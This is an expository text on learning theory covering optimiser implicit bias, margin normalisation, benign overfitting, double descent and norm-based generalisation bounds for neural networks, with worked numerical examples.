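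Most large networks are trained with optimisers such as Adam rather than pure gradient descent or steepest descent. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so all the weights move by similar amounts, much as in sign descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam reaches the maximum ℓ∞ margin in logistic regression. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, extend this to several classes and show that Adam's margin approaches its maximum at a rate of about 1/t^(1/3), far faster than the 1/log t of ordinary gradient descent.

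These proofs leave out a small constant that practical versions of Adam add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In experiments with that constant, Fan and colleagues saw the weights first move towards the maximum ℓ∞ margin. After about 10,000 steps, when the gradients had become as small as the constant, the ℓ∞ margin began to fall and the ℓ2 margin to rise. Fan and colleagues think that practical training seldom lasts long enough to reach this reversal.

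The proofs also assume that each step uses the whole training set. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, analyse Adam with one example per step. If all the features of each example have the same absolute value, as in (3, 3, −3, −3), every weight has an equally large gradient on that example, so dividing by the typical gradient size scales all the weights' updates equally. Adam then converges to the maximum ℓ2 margin, whereas full-batch Adam on the same data converges to the maximum ℓ∞ margin. On ten random points with 50 features, one-example Adam reached a direction that matched neither solution but was closer to the ℓ2 one. Signum, which is sign descent with a running average of the gradients, still converges to the maximum ℓ∞ margin at any batch size if the average is long enough.

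Muon is a newer optimiser for weight matrices that developers have used to train large language models. In its ideal form, it sets all the nonzero singular values of the gradient matrix to 1, so the step has the same size in every direction the gradient covers. Fan and colleagues showed that this kind of step, without Muon's running average of past gradients, maximises the margin in the spectral norm. In practice, Muon approximates this step by dividing the gradient by its Frobenius norm plus a small constant, usually 10⁻⁷, and then applying a polynomial formula five times.

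Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, prove that this approximation changes the limit. Once the gradient is much smaller than the constant, the input to the polynomial is close to zero, where the polynomial is almost linear. The step is then nearly a fixed multiple of the gradient, as in gradient descent, and the weights converge to the maximum margin in the Frobenius norm. In one test, the only example was a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. The Frobenius margin is largest when the diagonal weights are in the ratio 2 to 1, and the spectral margin is largest when they are equal. Over 500,000 steps, the ratio approached 2 for every positive constant they tried. Without the constant, five rounds of the usual polynomial gave a ratio between 5/9 and 3/4, which maximises neither margin. Their proofs cover linear classifiers trained on the whole data set at each step.

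For an Adam-trained classifier, the size of the largest weight (the ℓ∞ norm) may be better to follow than the ℓ2 norm. A model with 10,000 weights of size 1 has the same ℓ∞ norm as a model with one such weight and zeros elsewhere, but the first has an ℓ2 norm of 100 and the second has an ℓ2 norm of 1. The right norm can also change during a run, as it does between the two phases of Adam.

### When growth does carry information

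If the classes overlap in the training data, the logistic loss usually has a finite minimum. Suppose there are 100 examples at (1, 0) and 100 at (−1, 0), with ten wrong labels in each group. Gradient descent then converges to a weight of log 9, or about 2.2, where the predicted probability is 90%. With one wrong label in each group, it converges to log 99, or about 4.6. The final norm depends on the data rather than on how long training lasted, and it is larger in the second case because the labels are more predictable, not because the rule is more complicated.

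The loss may have no finite minimum even when the data overlap. If a feature is nonzero for only one example, increasing its weight always lowers the loss on that example and does not affect the others, so the weight keeps growing however much the rest of the data overlap.

Fixing the functional margin also makes the norm informative, as in the hard-margin SVM. In logistic regression, one can fix the margin by stopping each run when its smallest functional margin reaches a chosen value, such as 5. The norm is then 5 for the examples at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and 50 for those at (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0). If the runs instead stopped after the same number of steps, their functional margins would differ, and the ratio of the norms would not be exactly ten.

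The square loss fixes the scale of the output because it penalizes overshooting a target as much as falling short. If there are fewer examples than features, many weight vectors usually fit the targets exactly. Gunasekar and colleagues explain that gradient descent converges to the one closest to its starting point because each step is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the weights never move in a direction perpendicular to all of them. If the weights start at zero, gradient descent converges to the smallest weight vector that fits the data exactly, called the minimum-norm interpolator.

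With targets of 1 and −1 at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), gradient descent on the square loss from the origin leads to w = (1, 0), and more training leaves it there. From a start at (0, 5), it ends at (1, 5). The final norm is 5.1, almost all of it due to the initial second coordinate, which doesn't affect the outputs on the training examples. The distance from the starting point is still 1, and gradient descent minimises this distance among the weights that fit the examples. For steepest descent in other norms, the limit under the square loss can depend on the step size and has no equally simple description.

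### Dividing by the norm

For a linear classifier, the geometric margin removes the effect of scale by dividing the margin by the weight norm. For the examples at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), it is 6.9/6.9 = 1 after 1,000 steps and 13.8/13.8 = 1 after a million.

A similar normalised margin can also be defined for many neural networks. A network is homogeneous of degree L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number α multiplies its output by α^L. For example, a three-layer network with no constant terms and the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, has degree 3, so doubling its weights multiplies its output by 8. The normalised margin is therefore the smallest output margin divided by ‖θ‖^L, where θ contains all the weights. If L is greater than 1, dividing by ‖θ‖ alone would leave a quantity that still grows with the weights.

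The margin can also be estimated from the training loss. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, use a smoothed version that, for the exponential loss, equals

log(1/total loss)/‖θ‖^L.

If m is the smallest margin, the total loss of n examples is between e^(−m) and n·e^(−m). The formula is therefore too low by at most (log n)/‖θ‖^L, which approaches zero as the weights grow.

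Normalising leaves open which norm to use. Gronich and Vardi prove that in smooth homogeneous networks, too, the margin that training favours depends on the optimiser. Adam without its small constant favours the ℓ∞ margin, and ideal Muon favours one normalised by a power of the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices. They assume that the learning rate decays suitably and that the weights converge in direction with a positive margin.

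In networks, this preference is also weaker than in logistic regression. The theorems guarantee only that the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum of the margin, and according to Vardi's survey, such a point need not even be a local maximum. Networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, are generally not homogeneous, so dividing the output by a single power of the norm does not remove the scale. In 2022 Vardi described the implicit bias of such networks as poorly understood, and the later results that Gronich and Vardi cite cover only certain kinds of them.

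Most of these results also describe the limit of infinite training, but real training stops. Vardi's survey reports that for the networks whose weights are products of k numbers, if training stops at a fixed loss, even one as low as 10⁻¹⁰, and the initial weights are large enough for that loss, training favours the ℓ2 margin instead of the one that leads to few nonzero weights.

A normalised margin doesn't measure effective complexity either, because it still depends on the units of the input. For example, if a rule sorts metal rods by length, changing the unit from metres to millimetres makes its normalised margin 1,000 times larger, even though the rule still sorts every rod the same way.

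## Norm growth from fitting noisy labels

In logistic regression on separable data, most of the late growth in the norm barely moves the decision boundary. The norm can also rise because the learned function becomes more complex. If a model fits training examples with wrong labels, its output has to change sharply near each of them, which requires larger weights. Despite this added complexity, the model often does almost as well on new data as one that did not fit the wrong labels.

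### How large the norm has to be

Suppose the inputs lie on a short line segment and noise has flipped some of their labels. As examples are added, neighbours with opposite labels lie closer together, so a function that fits them all has to oscillate faster. With a Gaussian kernel, this soon requires a very large norm.

Belkin and colleagues proved a general version of this in their 2018 paper on kernel learning. The n inputs come from a bounded region in d dimensions, and in part of that region the input does not settle the label. Take any function h that classifies every training example correctly, with a functional margin above some fixed t on at least a fixed share of them. With high probability, its RKHS norm satisfies

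‖h‖ > a·exp(b·n^(1/d)),

where a and b are positive constants. The condition on the margin fixes the scale of h. The result holds for every training method.

The proof is simplest if every training example has a margin of at least t. If the loss on an example is the amount by which its margin falls short of t, then h has zero training loss. Its average loss on new data is at least some positive constant that doesn't depend on n, because the label noise is unpredictable. The gap between the two losses is therefore at least that constant. By uniform convergence, such a gap is possible only if the capacity of the function class, measured here by its fat-shattering dimension, is at least proportional to n. For functions with norm at most B under a Gaussian kernel, the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is at most proportional to (log(B/γ))^d. So for fixed γ, B must grow at least exponentially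 in n^(1/d).

Most generalisation bounds for kernel methods contain a term ‖h‖^α/n^β, with fixed powers α and β. The exponential lower bound on the norm eventually outgrows every power of n, so these generalisation bounds tend to infinity as the data set grows. With d = 2 and a = b = 1, the norm must exceed about 22,000 for 100 examples and e^100 for 10,000.

Some bounds depend only on the logarithm of the norm, but Belkin and colleagues point out that these include a positive accuracy parameter and do not apply to exact interpolation. The constants would also have to be very tight. If 80% of the labels in a ten-class problem are random, the best possible classifier gets at least 72% of the labels wrong, and guessing gets 90% wrong. A useful bound on the test error of a classifier with zero training error would have to fall between 72% and 90%.

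The theorem is weaker in high dimensions. With d = 50, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples raises n^(1/d) only from 1.15 to 1.20. The norm can also diverge without noise. A noiseless classification rule jumps from −1 to +1 at its boundary, and no function with a finite norm under a Gaussian kernel has a jump. The interpolator's norm therefore grows without limit as examples accumulate near the boundary, even if the rule is a single threshold.

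### Kernel classifiers that fit everything

Belkin and colleagues trained kernel classifiers on six real data sets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN), two collections of speech recordings (TIMIT and HINT-S), and newsgroup messages. They compared exact interpolation with stopping after 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 passes through the data. The table gives the percentage of test labels each classifier got wrong.

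| Data set | Gaussian, best stopping point | Gaussian, interpolated | Laplacian, best stopping point | Laplacian, interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.21 | 1.24 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.74 | 51.56 | 48.79 | 48.75 |
| SVHN | 23.82 | 24.30 | 23.47 | 23.54 |
| TIMIT | 36.56 | 36.61 | 36.50 | 36.51 |
| HINT-S | 13.10 | 13.67 | 12.67 | 12.65 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 36.15 | 38.75 | 34.20 | 33.95 |

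The comparison favours early stopping because the table reports the stopping point with the lowest test error. Even so, interpolation raises test error by less than one percentage point in every case except the Gaussian kernel on the newsgroup messages.

Nobody knows how much noise these labels contain, so Belkin and colleagues also added some. In one experiment on MNIST, they replaced 10% of the labels with random ones, which made about 9% of all labels wrong. If the noise had not affected its training, a classifier with an error rate of e on clean labels would have an error rate of 9% + 0.9e on the noisy ones. The next table compares that figure with the actual error rate for 15,000 training examples. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, also fits every training label.

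| Method | Error, clean labels | Expected if training ignored the noise | Actual error, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel | 2.1% | 10.9% | 12.2% |
| Laplacian kernel | 2.4% | 11.2% | 11.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 4.6% | 13.1% | 21.2% |

Fitting the noise made the kernel classifiers worse by about a point or less, but it made the nearest-neighbour rule worse by eight points. So interpolation does not always give good results.

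The experiments measured the norms of Gaussian kernel classifiers on MNIST, TIMIT and two synthetic data sets with 50 features. In the first synthetic set, a single feature separates the classes almost perfectly. Adding 1% label noise raised the norm more than tenfold, while the test error rose to only about 1%. In the second set, the classes overlap, so even the best classifier gets 15.9% of labels wrong. Extra noise hardly changed the norm there, because the classifier already had noise to fit. The real data followed the same pattern. Adding 1% noise raised the norm considerably on MNIST, whose labels are mostly clear, but even 10% made little difference on TIMIT, where speech sounds are hard to tell apart.

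Belkin and colleagues concluded that kernel methods needed a theory that did not rely on norm-based bounds. The 2019 paper *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* likewise takes their results to show that the minimum norm cannot explain why these classifiers generalise.

### Where the noise goes

Linear regression shows more clearly how a model can fit noise without much harm. Suppose the label is y = x₁ + ξ, where x₁ is +1 or −1 at random and ξ is noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 0.5. Each input also has m = 10,000 junk features, which are unrelated to the label and take the value +s or −s at random, with s = 0.01. The best rule gives x₁ a weight of 1 and every junk feature a weight of 0. Its norm is 1, and its average squared error on new examples is σ² = 0.25, which comes entirely from the noise.

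Consider the minimum-norm interpolator for n = 100 training examples. Let zᵢ be the vector of junk features of example i, with squared length ms² = 1. Because the vectors contain so many random signs, those of different examples are nearly perpendicular. Adding ξᵢzᵢ/(ms²) to the junk weights therefore raises the output on example i by ξᵢ and hardly affects the other examples. It also adds ξᵢ²/(ms²) to the squared norm. Over all 100 examples, this adds about nσ²/(ms²) = 25, so the squared norm is about 26 and the norm is about 5.1 instead of 1.

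A new input has its own junk vector, nearly perpendicular to all the zᵢ. Each fitted noise value therefore changes the output on the new input by only about ξᵢ/√m, with a random sign. Together they change it by about σ√(n/m) = 0.05, which adds 0.0025 to the squared error. The weight on x₁ is also slightly off, because it is estimated from only 100 noisy labels, and this adds about σ²/n, another 0.0025. The total is 0.255, barely worse than the best rule's 0.25.

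Changing the junk features changes the norm and the error in different ways.

| Junk features | Size of each (s) | Weight norm | Squared error on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 5.1 | 0.255 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 50 | 0.255 |
| 200 | 0.07 | about 7 | about 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.51 |

When the junk features are ten times smaller, fitting the same noise takes weights ten times larger, but the effect on new inputs is the same. With 200 junk features, the junk vectors are far from perpendicular, so the fitted noise affects predictions on new inputs. With 10,000 junk features of size 0.1, each junk vector has a squared length of 100, so fitting labels through them takes only small weights. The method then fits much of the signal through them too, and the weight on x₁ falls to about 0.5. The resulting model has a smaller norm than the best rule but twice its error.

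The serial numbers in the earlier rod-sorting example are an extreme case of irrelevant features that can help fit the training labels. Each is nonzero for only one training rod, so a rule could use them to fit any noise in the labels without changing its predictions for new rods.

### When fitting noise is harmless

Researchers call this benign overfitting. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out which input distributions allow it for the minimum-norm interpolator. They rank the directions in input space by variance, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and split them into k important ones and a tail of weak ones. The cut comes at the first point where the tail's total variance is at least a certain multiple of n times its largest member. The tail has an effective rank of

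r = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², summed over i > k,

which is the number of directions in the tail if they all have the same variance, and less otherwise. Up to a constant factor, the average excess of the squared error over the best possible value is then at least

σ²·(k/n + n/r).

In the first row of the table, k = 1 and r = 10,000, so this formula gives 0.25 × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.005, which matches the direct calculation. An upper bound has the same form, with an extra term for lost signal. That term is small if the ratio of the total variance to the largest variance is small compared with n. In the last row of the table, the ratio is about 101 and n is 100, so this condition isn't met.

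These conditions are hard to meet together, because the tail must contain many directions of similar variance but have a small total variance. For a fixed infinite list of variances, Bartlett and colleagues show that very few rates of decay qualify. Variances of 1/i² and even 1/i^1.01 fall too fast, while 1/(i·ln²(i + 1)) works. Benign overfitting is much easier to get if the number of features is finite and grows faster than n. Adding a small, equal amount of noise to every feature is then enough, even if the original variances fall exponentially.

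When kernels interpolate noisy data in a few dimensions, the error usually does not go to zero as the number of samples n grows. *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* (2018) gives a lower bound on the error for the Laplacian kernel in any fixed odd number of dimensions, whatever the bandwidth. According to *On the Multiple Descent of Minimum-Norm Interpolants* (2019), the error does go to zero when the dimension grows as n^α, for most α between 0 and 1, although the norm is hard to control when there is noise.

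In a middle case, which *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) describes as tempered overfitting, the error stays bounded but never reaches the best possible value. The digit experiments cannot distinguish this from benign overfitting because they stop at a finite number of examples.

### Double descent

In the junk-feature example, the number of features matters as well as their total variance. If the total variance stays at 1 but the number of features falls from 10,000 to 110, just above the number of training examples, the norm rises from 5.1 to roughly 17 and the squared error from 0.255 to roughly 3. Adding parameters back lowers both the norm and the error.

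This is half of a pattern that Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2019). As a model gets more parameters, its test error falls and then rises, as textbooks teach. The error peaks at the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly. Beyond that point the error falls again, often below its earlier minimum.

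One explanation for the second descent in test error is based on the weight norm. At the threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit the training data, typically only one setting of the weights fits, even if the resulting function is erratic. In a larger model, many settings fit, and training finds the one with the smallest norm. Each added parameter allows more settings that fit, so the smallest norm among them tends to fall.

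One illustration fits a curve to ten data points with one-dimensional inputs, using random ReLU features. Each feature is max(v₁x + v₂, 0), with v₁ and v₂ drawn at random and then fixed. With 40 features, the fitted curve has a norm of about 695. With 4,000 features, the norm is about 159 and the curve looks much smoother, though both curves pass through all ten points. These norms are multiplied by the square root of the number of features, to offset the drop that comes from spreading the same function over more features. In a similar experiment with 10,000 MNIST digits, both the norm and the test error peaked at 10,000 random features. The kernel classifier that corresponds to infinitely many features had the lowest test error.

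The norm is informative in the double-descent experiments, although in 2018 some of the same researchers had found little connection between norm and accuracy. The two papers make different comparisons. In the double-descent experiments, all the models beyond the threshold fit the same labels, and those with smaller norms fit them more smoothly. The 2018 experiments compared norms across data sets with different amounts of noise, and there the norm mostly reflected how much noise the model had to fit. Belkin and colleagues proved their explanation of double descent only for data without noise.

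### Test error plotted against the norm

If the norm explains double descent, a plot of test error against norm should look simpler than a plot against the number of parameters. Wang and colleagues tested this for linear regression and random-feature models in *The φ Curve* (NeurIPS 2025) and found no second descent. As a random-feature model grows towards the interpolation threshold, its norm rises and its test error follows the usual U shape. Beyond the threshold, the norm and error fall together along a nearly straight line. The curve turns back on itself, so one norm can correspond to two different test errors.

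For linear regression there is an exact formula if all d features are independent and have variance 1. Let S be the squared norm of the trained weights and w* the true weight vector. For large n and d, the excess error of the minimum-norm solution is

S − ‖w*‖² if d < n, and

√( (S − ‖w*‖² + σ²)² + 4‖w*‖²σ² ) − σ² if d > n.

Wang and colleagues plot this for d = 500, ‖w*‖² = 10 and σ² = 1, keeping the number of features fixed and varying the number of training examples. This gives the following values.

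| Training examples | Squared norm S | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.25 | 8.25 |
| 342 | 9.0 | 5.3 |
| 400 | 12 | 6.0 |
| 475 | 28.5 | 19.5 |
| 550 | 20 | 10 |
| 750 | 12 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 10.3 | 0.33 |

Up to 342 examples, the norm rises mainly because the model is learning the true weights, and the error falls. Between 342 and 500 examples, the norm rises mainly because the model is fitting noise with fewer spare directions, and the error rises too. After 500 examples, the model can no longer fit every label, and both the norm and the error fall. Someone who saw only the squared norm rise from 2.25 to 9, or from 12 to 28.5, could not tell whether the model was mainly learning the true weights or fitting noise.

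The squared norm is 12 with both 400 and 750 examples, but the excess error is 6 with 400 and 2 with 750. The model with more features than examples does worse, the reverse of the result for random-feature models. The random-feature comparison changes the size of the model and keeps the training data fixed, while the better model in the linear table has more data.

### Which solution the optimiser picks

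These results all concern the interpolator with the smallest ℓ2 norm, which not every training method reaches. In *Closed-form ℓr norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression*, Zhang and Louis (2025) studied how other norms of the interpolator with the smallest ℓp norm, for 1 < p ≤ 2, change as the data set grows. The inputs are again independent features of equal variance, and the number of features grows in proportion to n.

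The answer depends on a threshold of 2(p − 1). Once n is large enough, the ℓr norm of the solution levels off if r is above the threshold. If r is below it, the norm keeps growing in proportion to

n^(1/r − 1/(2(p − 1))).

With the same true rule and noise, the ℓ1 norm (r = 1) can level off or grow, depending on p. If p = 1.25, the threshold is 0.5 and the norm levels off. If p = 1.75, the threshold is 1.5 and the norm grows as n^(1/3), or tenfold for every thousandfold increase in data.

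In the smallest-ℓp solution, each weight is roughly proportional to its feature's total correlation with the labels, raised to the power 1/(p − 1). For a useful feature, this correlation grows in proportion to n. For a useless feature, it is a sum of random terms and grows only as √n. With p = 1.5 the power is 2, so the ratio of useful to useless weights grows in proportion to n, and the useless weights soon become negligible. With p close to 2 the power is close to 1, and thousands of small useless weights remain and add up.

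Zhang and Louis tested this with 50,000 features of which only one mattered. For p = 1.5, the norms above the threshold levelled off at about 1,400 examples, as the theory predicted. For p = 1.9, all the norms they tracked were still rising roughly as √n at the end of the range.

Diagonal linear networks, in which the weight on each feature is a product of trained numbers, behaved similarly, with the size of the initial weights playing the role of p. The learning rate also affected the norm when the labels were noisy, but made almost no difference without noise. At the highest noise level tested, the ℓ1.1 norm rose steadily with n under a learning rate of 0.1, whereas under 0.001 it rose at first and then settled back towards a plateau. The formulas cover exact interpolation with squared error and Gaussian inputs, and their match with the networks was found by experiment.

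### Bounds that allow for the noise

*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) showed that, in linear regression, norm-based theory can explain how a model that fits noise still predicts well. The 2018 kernel paper had left the impression that it could not. The usual guarantee applies to every predictor with norm at most B, whether or not it fits the data, and Nagarajan and Kolter had raised serious doubts about such guarantees for high-dimensional models. Koehler and colleagues kept the norm limit but included only the predictors that fit the training data exactly.

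*Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models* (2021) shows how much restricting the guarantee to interpolators can matter for random-feature models. With noisy labels, the usual guarantee becomes useless as the data set grows, while the restricted guarantee approaches a finite constant.

Let T be the total variance of the weak directions. Leaving out correction factors that tend to 1, the theorem of Koehler and colleagues limits the squared error on new data, for every interpolator with norm at most B, to

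B²T/n.

They also show that the smallest norm of any interpolator is at most about

‖w*‖ + σ√(n/T).

The first term is the cost of the signal and the second the cost of the noise. Using this norm as B gives a limit of

(σ + ‖w*‖√(T/n))²,

which tends to σ², the best possible error, if T grows more slowly than n. The norm may grow as √n without spoiling the guarantee, because the bound divides its square by n.

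For the first three rows of the junk-feature table, B²T/n is about 0.26, 0.25 and 0.5, close to the actual errors, even though the norms are 5.1, 50 and 7. For the last row it is 1.0, twice the actual error, because the theorem requires B to be at least the norm of the true rule. The guarantee can also stay nearly constant while the norm rises. With a million junk features of size 0.001, going from 100 to 10,000 examples raises the norm from about 5 to 50, but B²T/n stays close to 0.25.

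The leading constant in such a bound has to be exactly 1. Earlier results had the same form but larger constants, and even a factor of 2 would leave a limit of twice the noise level, however much data there was. For the same reason, the guarantee in this theory weakens when an interpolator's norm is larger than the signal and the noise require. At 1.1 times the smallest possible norm, the limit is about 1.21σ², which is 21% above the best possible error.

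Three conditions must hold as n grows. The number of important directions must be small compared with n, ‖w*‖√(T/n) must tend to zero, and the effective rank of the weak directions must be large compared with n. A Gaussian kernel in a few dimensions fails the third condition because its variances fall off too fast. The result is therefore consistent with the exponential lower bound on the norm. The kernel has too few directions of similar strength to absorb the noise, and the remaining directions are so weak that using them requires enormous weights.

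The correction factors are not small in practice. They contain a constant that the proof shows only to be at most 66, so with a single important direction, the guarantee applies only with at least about 20,000 examples, even at 75% confidence. The theorem also requires Gaussian inputs and zero training error, and Koehler and colleagues left its extension to deep networks as an open question.

They expected a version to hold for other input distributions. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, have since proved that benign overfitting itself does not need Gaussian inputs for the smallest-ℓp-norm interpolator with any p above 1. Their conditions for p = 2 match those of Bartlett and colleagues. For p = 1, the Gaussian assumption is essential. Koehler and colleagues had shown that the smallest-ℓ1-norm interpolator can approach the best possible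 error if the inputs are Gaussian and the number of features grows faster than exponentially with n. Barzilai and Shamir give a case in which each feature takes only the values +s and −s, and the interpolator's excess error grows at least in proportion to σ²·log n, with a probability that does not shrink as n increases.

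## Norms of neural networks, and changes of weights that leave the function alone

A linear classifier has a single weight vector, but a network has a weight matrix for each layer, and each layer acts on the output of the one before. Extending the margin theorems to networks therefore requires combining the layers' norms into one number. Many different settings of the weights can also produce the same function, so two networks with identical outputs on every input may have very different norms.

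### The size of the weights instead of their number

Bartlett (1996), in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, studied networks of sigmoid units, each of which applies a smooth, bounded function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose that the network has L layers and that the absolute values of the weights into any one unit add up to at most A. Take the share of training examples that the network gets wrong or classifies with too small a margin. For a fixed margin and inputs of limited size, and ignoring logarithmic factors in n, the test error exceeds that share by at most about

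(cA)^(L(L+1)/2)·√(log d / n),

where d is the number of input features and c a constant. The number of hidden units does not appear.

The number of units drops out because a small sample of them can approximate the sum over all of them. Suppose a unit adds up the outputs of a billion others, each between −1 and 1, with weights whose absolute values total A. We can pick k of those units at random, with probability proportional to the absolute values of their weights, and give each pick a weight of A/k with its original sign. The new sum matches the old one with a typical error of at most A/√k. For A = 10 and an error of 0.1, 10,000 units are enough.

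Bartlett presented the result as a plausible explanation of why networks with more weights than training examples could work, and as support for weight decay and early stopping. The result is weak as a numerical guarantee because doubling A multiplies the penalty by 8 in a two-layer network and by 32,768 in a five-layer one.

### Multiplying the norms of the layers

Most later theorems concern ReLU networks, where doubling the weights of any one layer doubles the output (if there are no constant terms). The norms of the layers therefore combine by multiplication. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, proved that the Rademacher complexity of networks with L layers is at most

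2^(L−1)·‖W₁‖_F·…·‖W_L‖_F·R/√n,

where ‖W_j‖_F is a cap on the Frobenius norm of layer j and R is the largest length of an input. With one layer, this is the linear result BR/√n. The width of the layers again has no effect.

The proof removes one layer at a time, and each ReLU step doubles the penalty. A ten-layer network has nine such steps, which multiply the penalty by 512. Because the penalty shrinks only as 1/√n with n examples, offsetting that factor takes about 262,000 times as many examples.

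A cap on the norm of all the weights, ‖θ‖, also limits the product of the layers' norms, which is at most (‖θ‖/√L)^L for a network with L layers. Doubling ‖θ‖ in a ten-layer network raises this limit 1,024-fold. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro show that some exponential dependence on depth is unavoidable when only the overall norm is capped. A product of 1,000 requires an overall norm of at least 44.7 with two layers but only 6.3 with ten. Comparing the weight norms of networks of different depth is therefore misleading, even when each network has the smallest norm it could have.

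The type of norm matters too. Replacing a hidden unit with H copies of itself and dividing all their incoming and outgoing weights by √H leaves the function and the sum of squared weights unchanged, but makes each of these weights √H times smaller. So a cap on the largest weight doesn't restrict the function if the network can be arbitrarily wide. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro prove that in networks with at least three layers, every ℓp norm with p above 2 has this defect.

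### Spectral norms and a milder dependence on depth

The Frobenius norm of the 100 × 100 identity matrix is 10, although the matrix leaves every input unchanged. For ten such layers, the product of the Frobenius norms is 10¹⁰. Each layer's spectral norm is 1, because no layer stretches any input, so the product of the spectral norms is also 1.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, built a bound on this norm. They define a network's output margin on an example as the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound is

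test error ≤ (share of training examples with output margin below ρ) + R·S/(ρ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n),

with a spectral complexity of

S = ‖W₁‖_σ·…·‖W_L‖_σ·( Σⱼ (‖W_j‖₂,₁/‖W_j‖_σ)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

Here ‖W‖_σ is the spectral norm of W, and ‖W‖₂,₁ is the sum of the lengths of its rows, with one row for each unit. The product of spectral norms limits how fast the output can change with the input. The second factor accounts for the number of directions in which each layer acts. It can also use each layer's distance from a reference matrix chosen before training, such as the identity, instead of the layer's size.

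The bound needs both the norms and the margin. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound with a margin but no norms would be invalid, because scaling up the weights could push that bound towards zero.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky also trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with no weight decay or normalisation. The norms of its weights kept growing, but the distribution of its margins, divided by S, stabilised. Logistic regression shows the same pattern late in training, when growth in the norm mostly changes the scale of the output.

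Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, returned to Frobenius norms and reduced the factor 2^L to about √L:

√L·‖W₁‖_F·…·‖W_L‖_F·R/√n.

The proof peels off the layers as before, but inside the logarithm of an average of exponentials. The factors of 2 still multiply to 2^L, but the logarithm turns this into a term proportional to L, and balancing that term against the others leaves a factor of √L.

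The table gives the factor that replaces the linear norm cap B in each bound, omitting constants. The first network has ten 100 × 100 identity layers. The second has one unit per layer, and all its weights are 1.

| Bound | Factor | Ten identity layers | Ten single weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius, 2015 | 2^(L−1) × product of Frobenius norms | 5.1 × 10¹² | 512 |
| Spectral, 2017 | S | 3,162 | 32 |
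| Frobenius, improved | √L × product of Frobenius norms | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 3.2 |

The spectral bound is far better for the wide network, and the improved Frobenius bound is better for the thin one. Ideally the last column would contain 1, because a chain of single units computes nothing that a single ReLU unit cannot. Golowich and colleagues used this example to argue that depth should not always count. They also proved a bound that does not depend on depth at all. If P is the product of the Frobenius norms and Γ a lower limit on the product of the spectral norms, the complexity is at most about

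R·P·√( log(P/Γ)/√n ).

In exchange, the bound decreases more slowly with n, as 1/n^(1/4). P itself also usually depends on depth. For example, if each of the L layers has a Frobenius norm of 2, P is 2^L.

Capping only the spectral norms of a ReLU network's weights does not make its complexity independent of width. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that under such caps, the number of points a two-layer ReLU network can label in every way, with a fixed margin, grows in proportion to its width. They illustrate the cause with a matrix whose entries have random signs. If it is 10,000 × 10,000 with entries of +0.01 or −0.01, its spectral norm is only about 2, because the signs mostly cancel. Taking the absolute value of every entry, a simple nonlinearity, removes the cancellation and raises the norm to 100. If a sufficiently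 smooth activation function replaces ReLU, capping the spectral norms is enough to remove the dependence on width.

### Bounds that use low rank

A matrix of rank r whose nonzero singular values are all 1 has a Frobenius norm of √r. The bounds based on Frobenius norms therefore require a number of examples proportional to r^L, which is ten billion for ten layers of rank 10. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, replaced this with a gap of about

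L·√(width × r / n),

again without logarithmic factors. Counting parameters would give the square of the width instead of width × r. With ten layers of width 1,000 and rank 10, the required number of examples is of the order of a million instead of 100 million.

Trained matrices rarely have an exact low rank, so the full theorem uses the sum of the singular values raised to a power p between 0 and 2. Suppose a matrix has two singular values of 1 and 98 of 0.01. Its rank is 100, but this sum is 11.8 for p = 0.5 and 3.0 for p = 1. The proof splits the singular values at a threshold. Few singular values lie above it, so counting parameters is enough for that part of the matrix, and the rest has a small norm.

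With a larger p, small singular values count for less, but the bound becomes more sensitive to the scale of the weights. The required number of examples grows with the product of the spectral norms raised to the power 2p/(p + 2). This power is 1 at p = 2 and 0 at p = 0, where the norms enter only through logarithms. At p = 0, a network whose weights grew tenfold without a change in rank would therefore keep almost the same guarantee.

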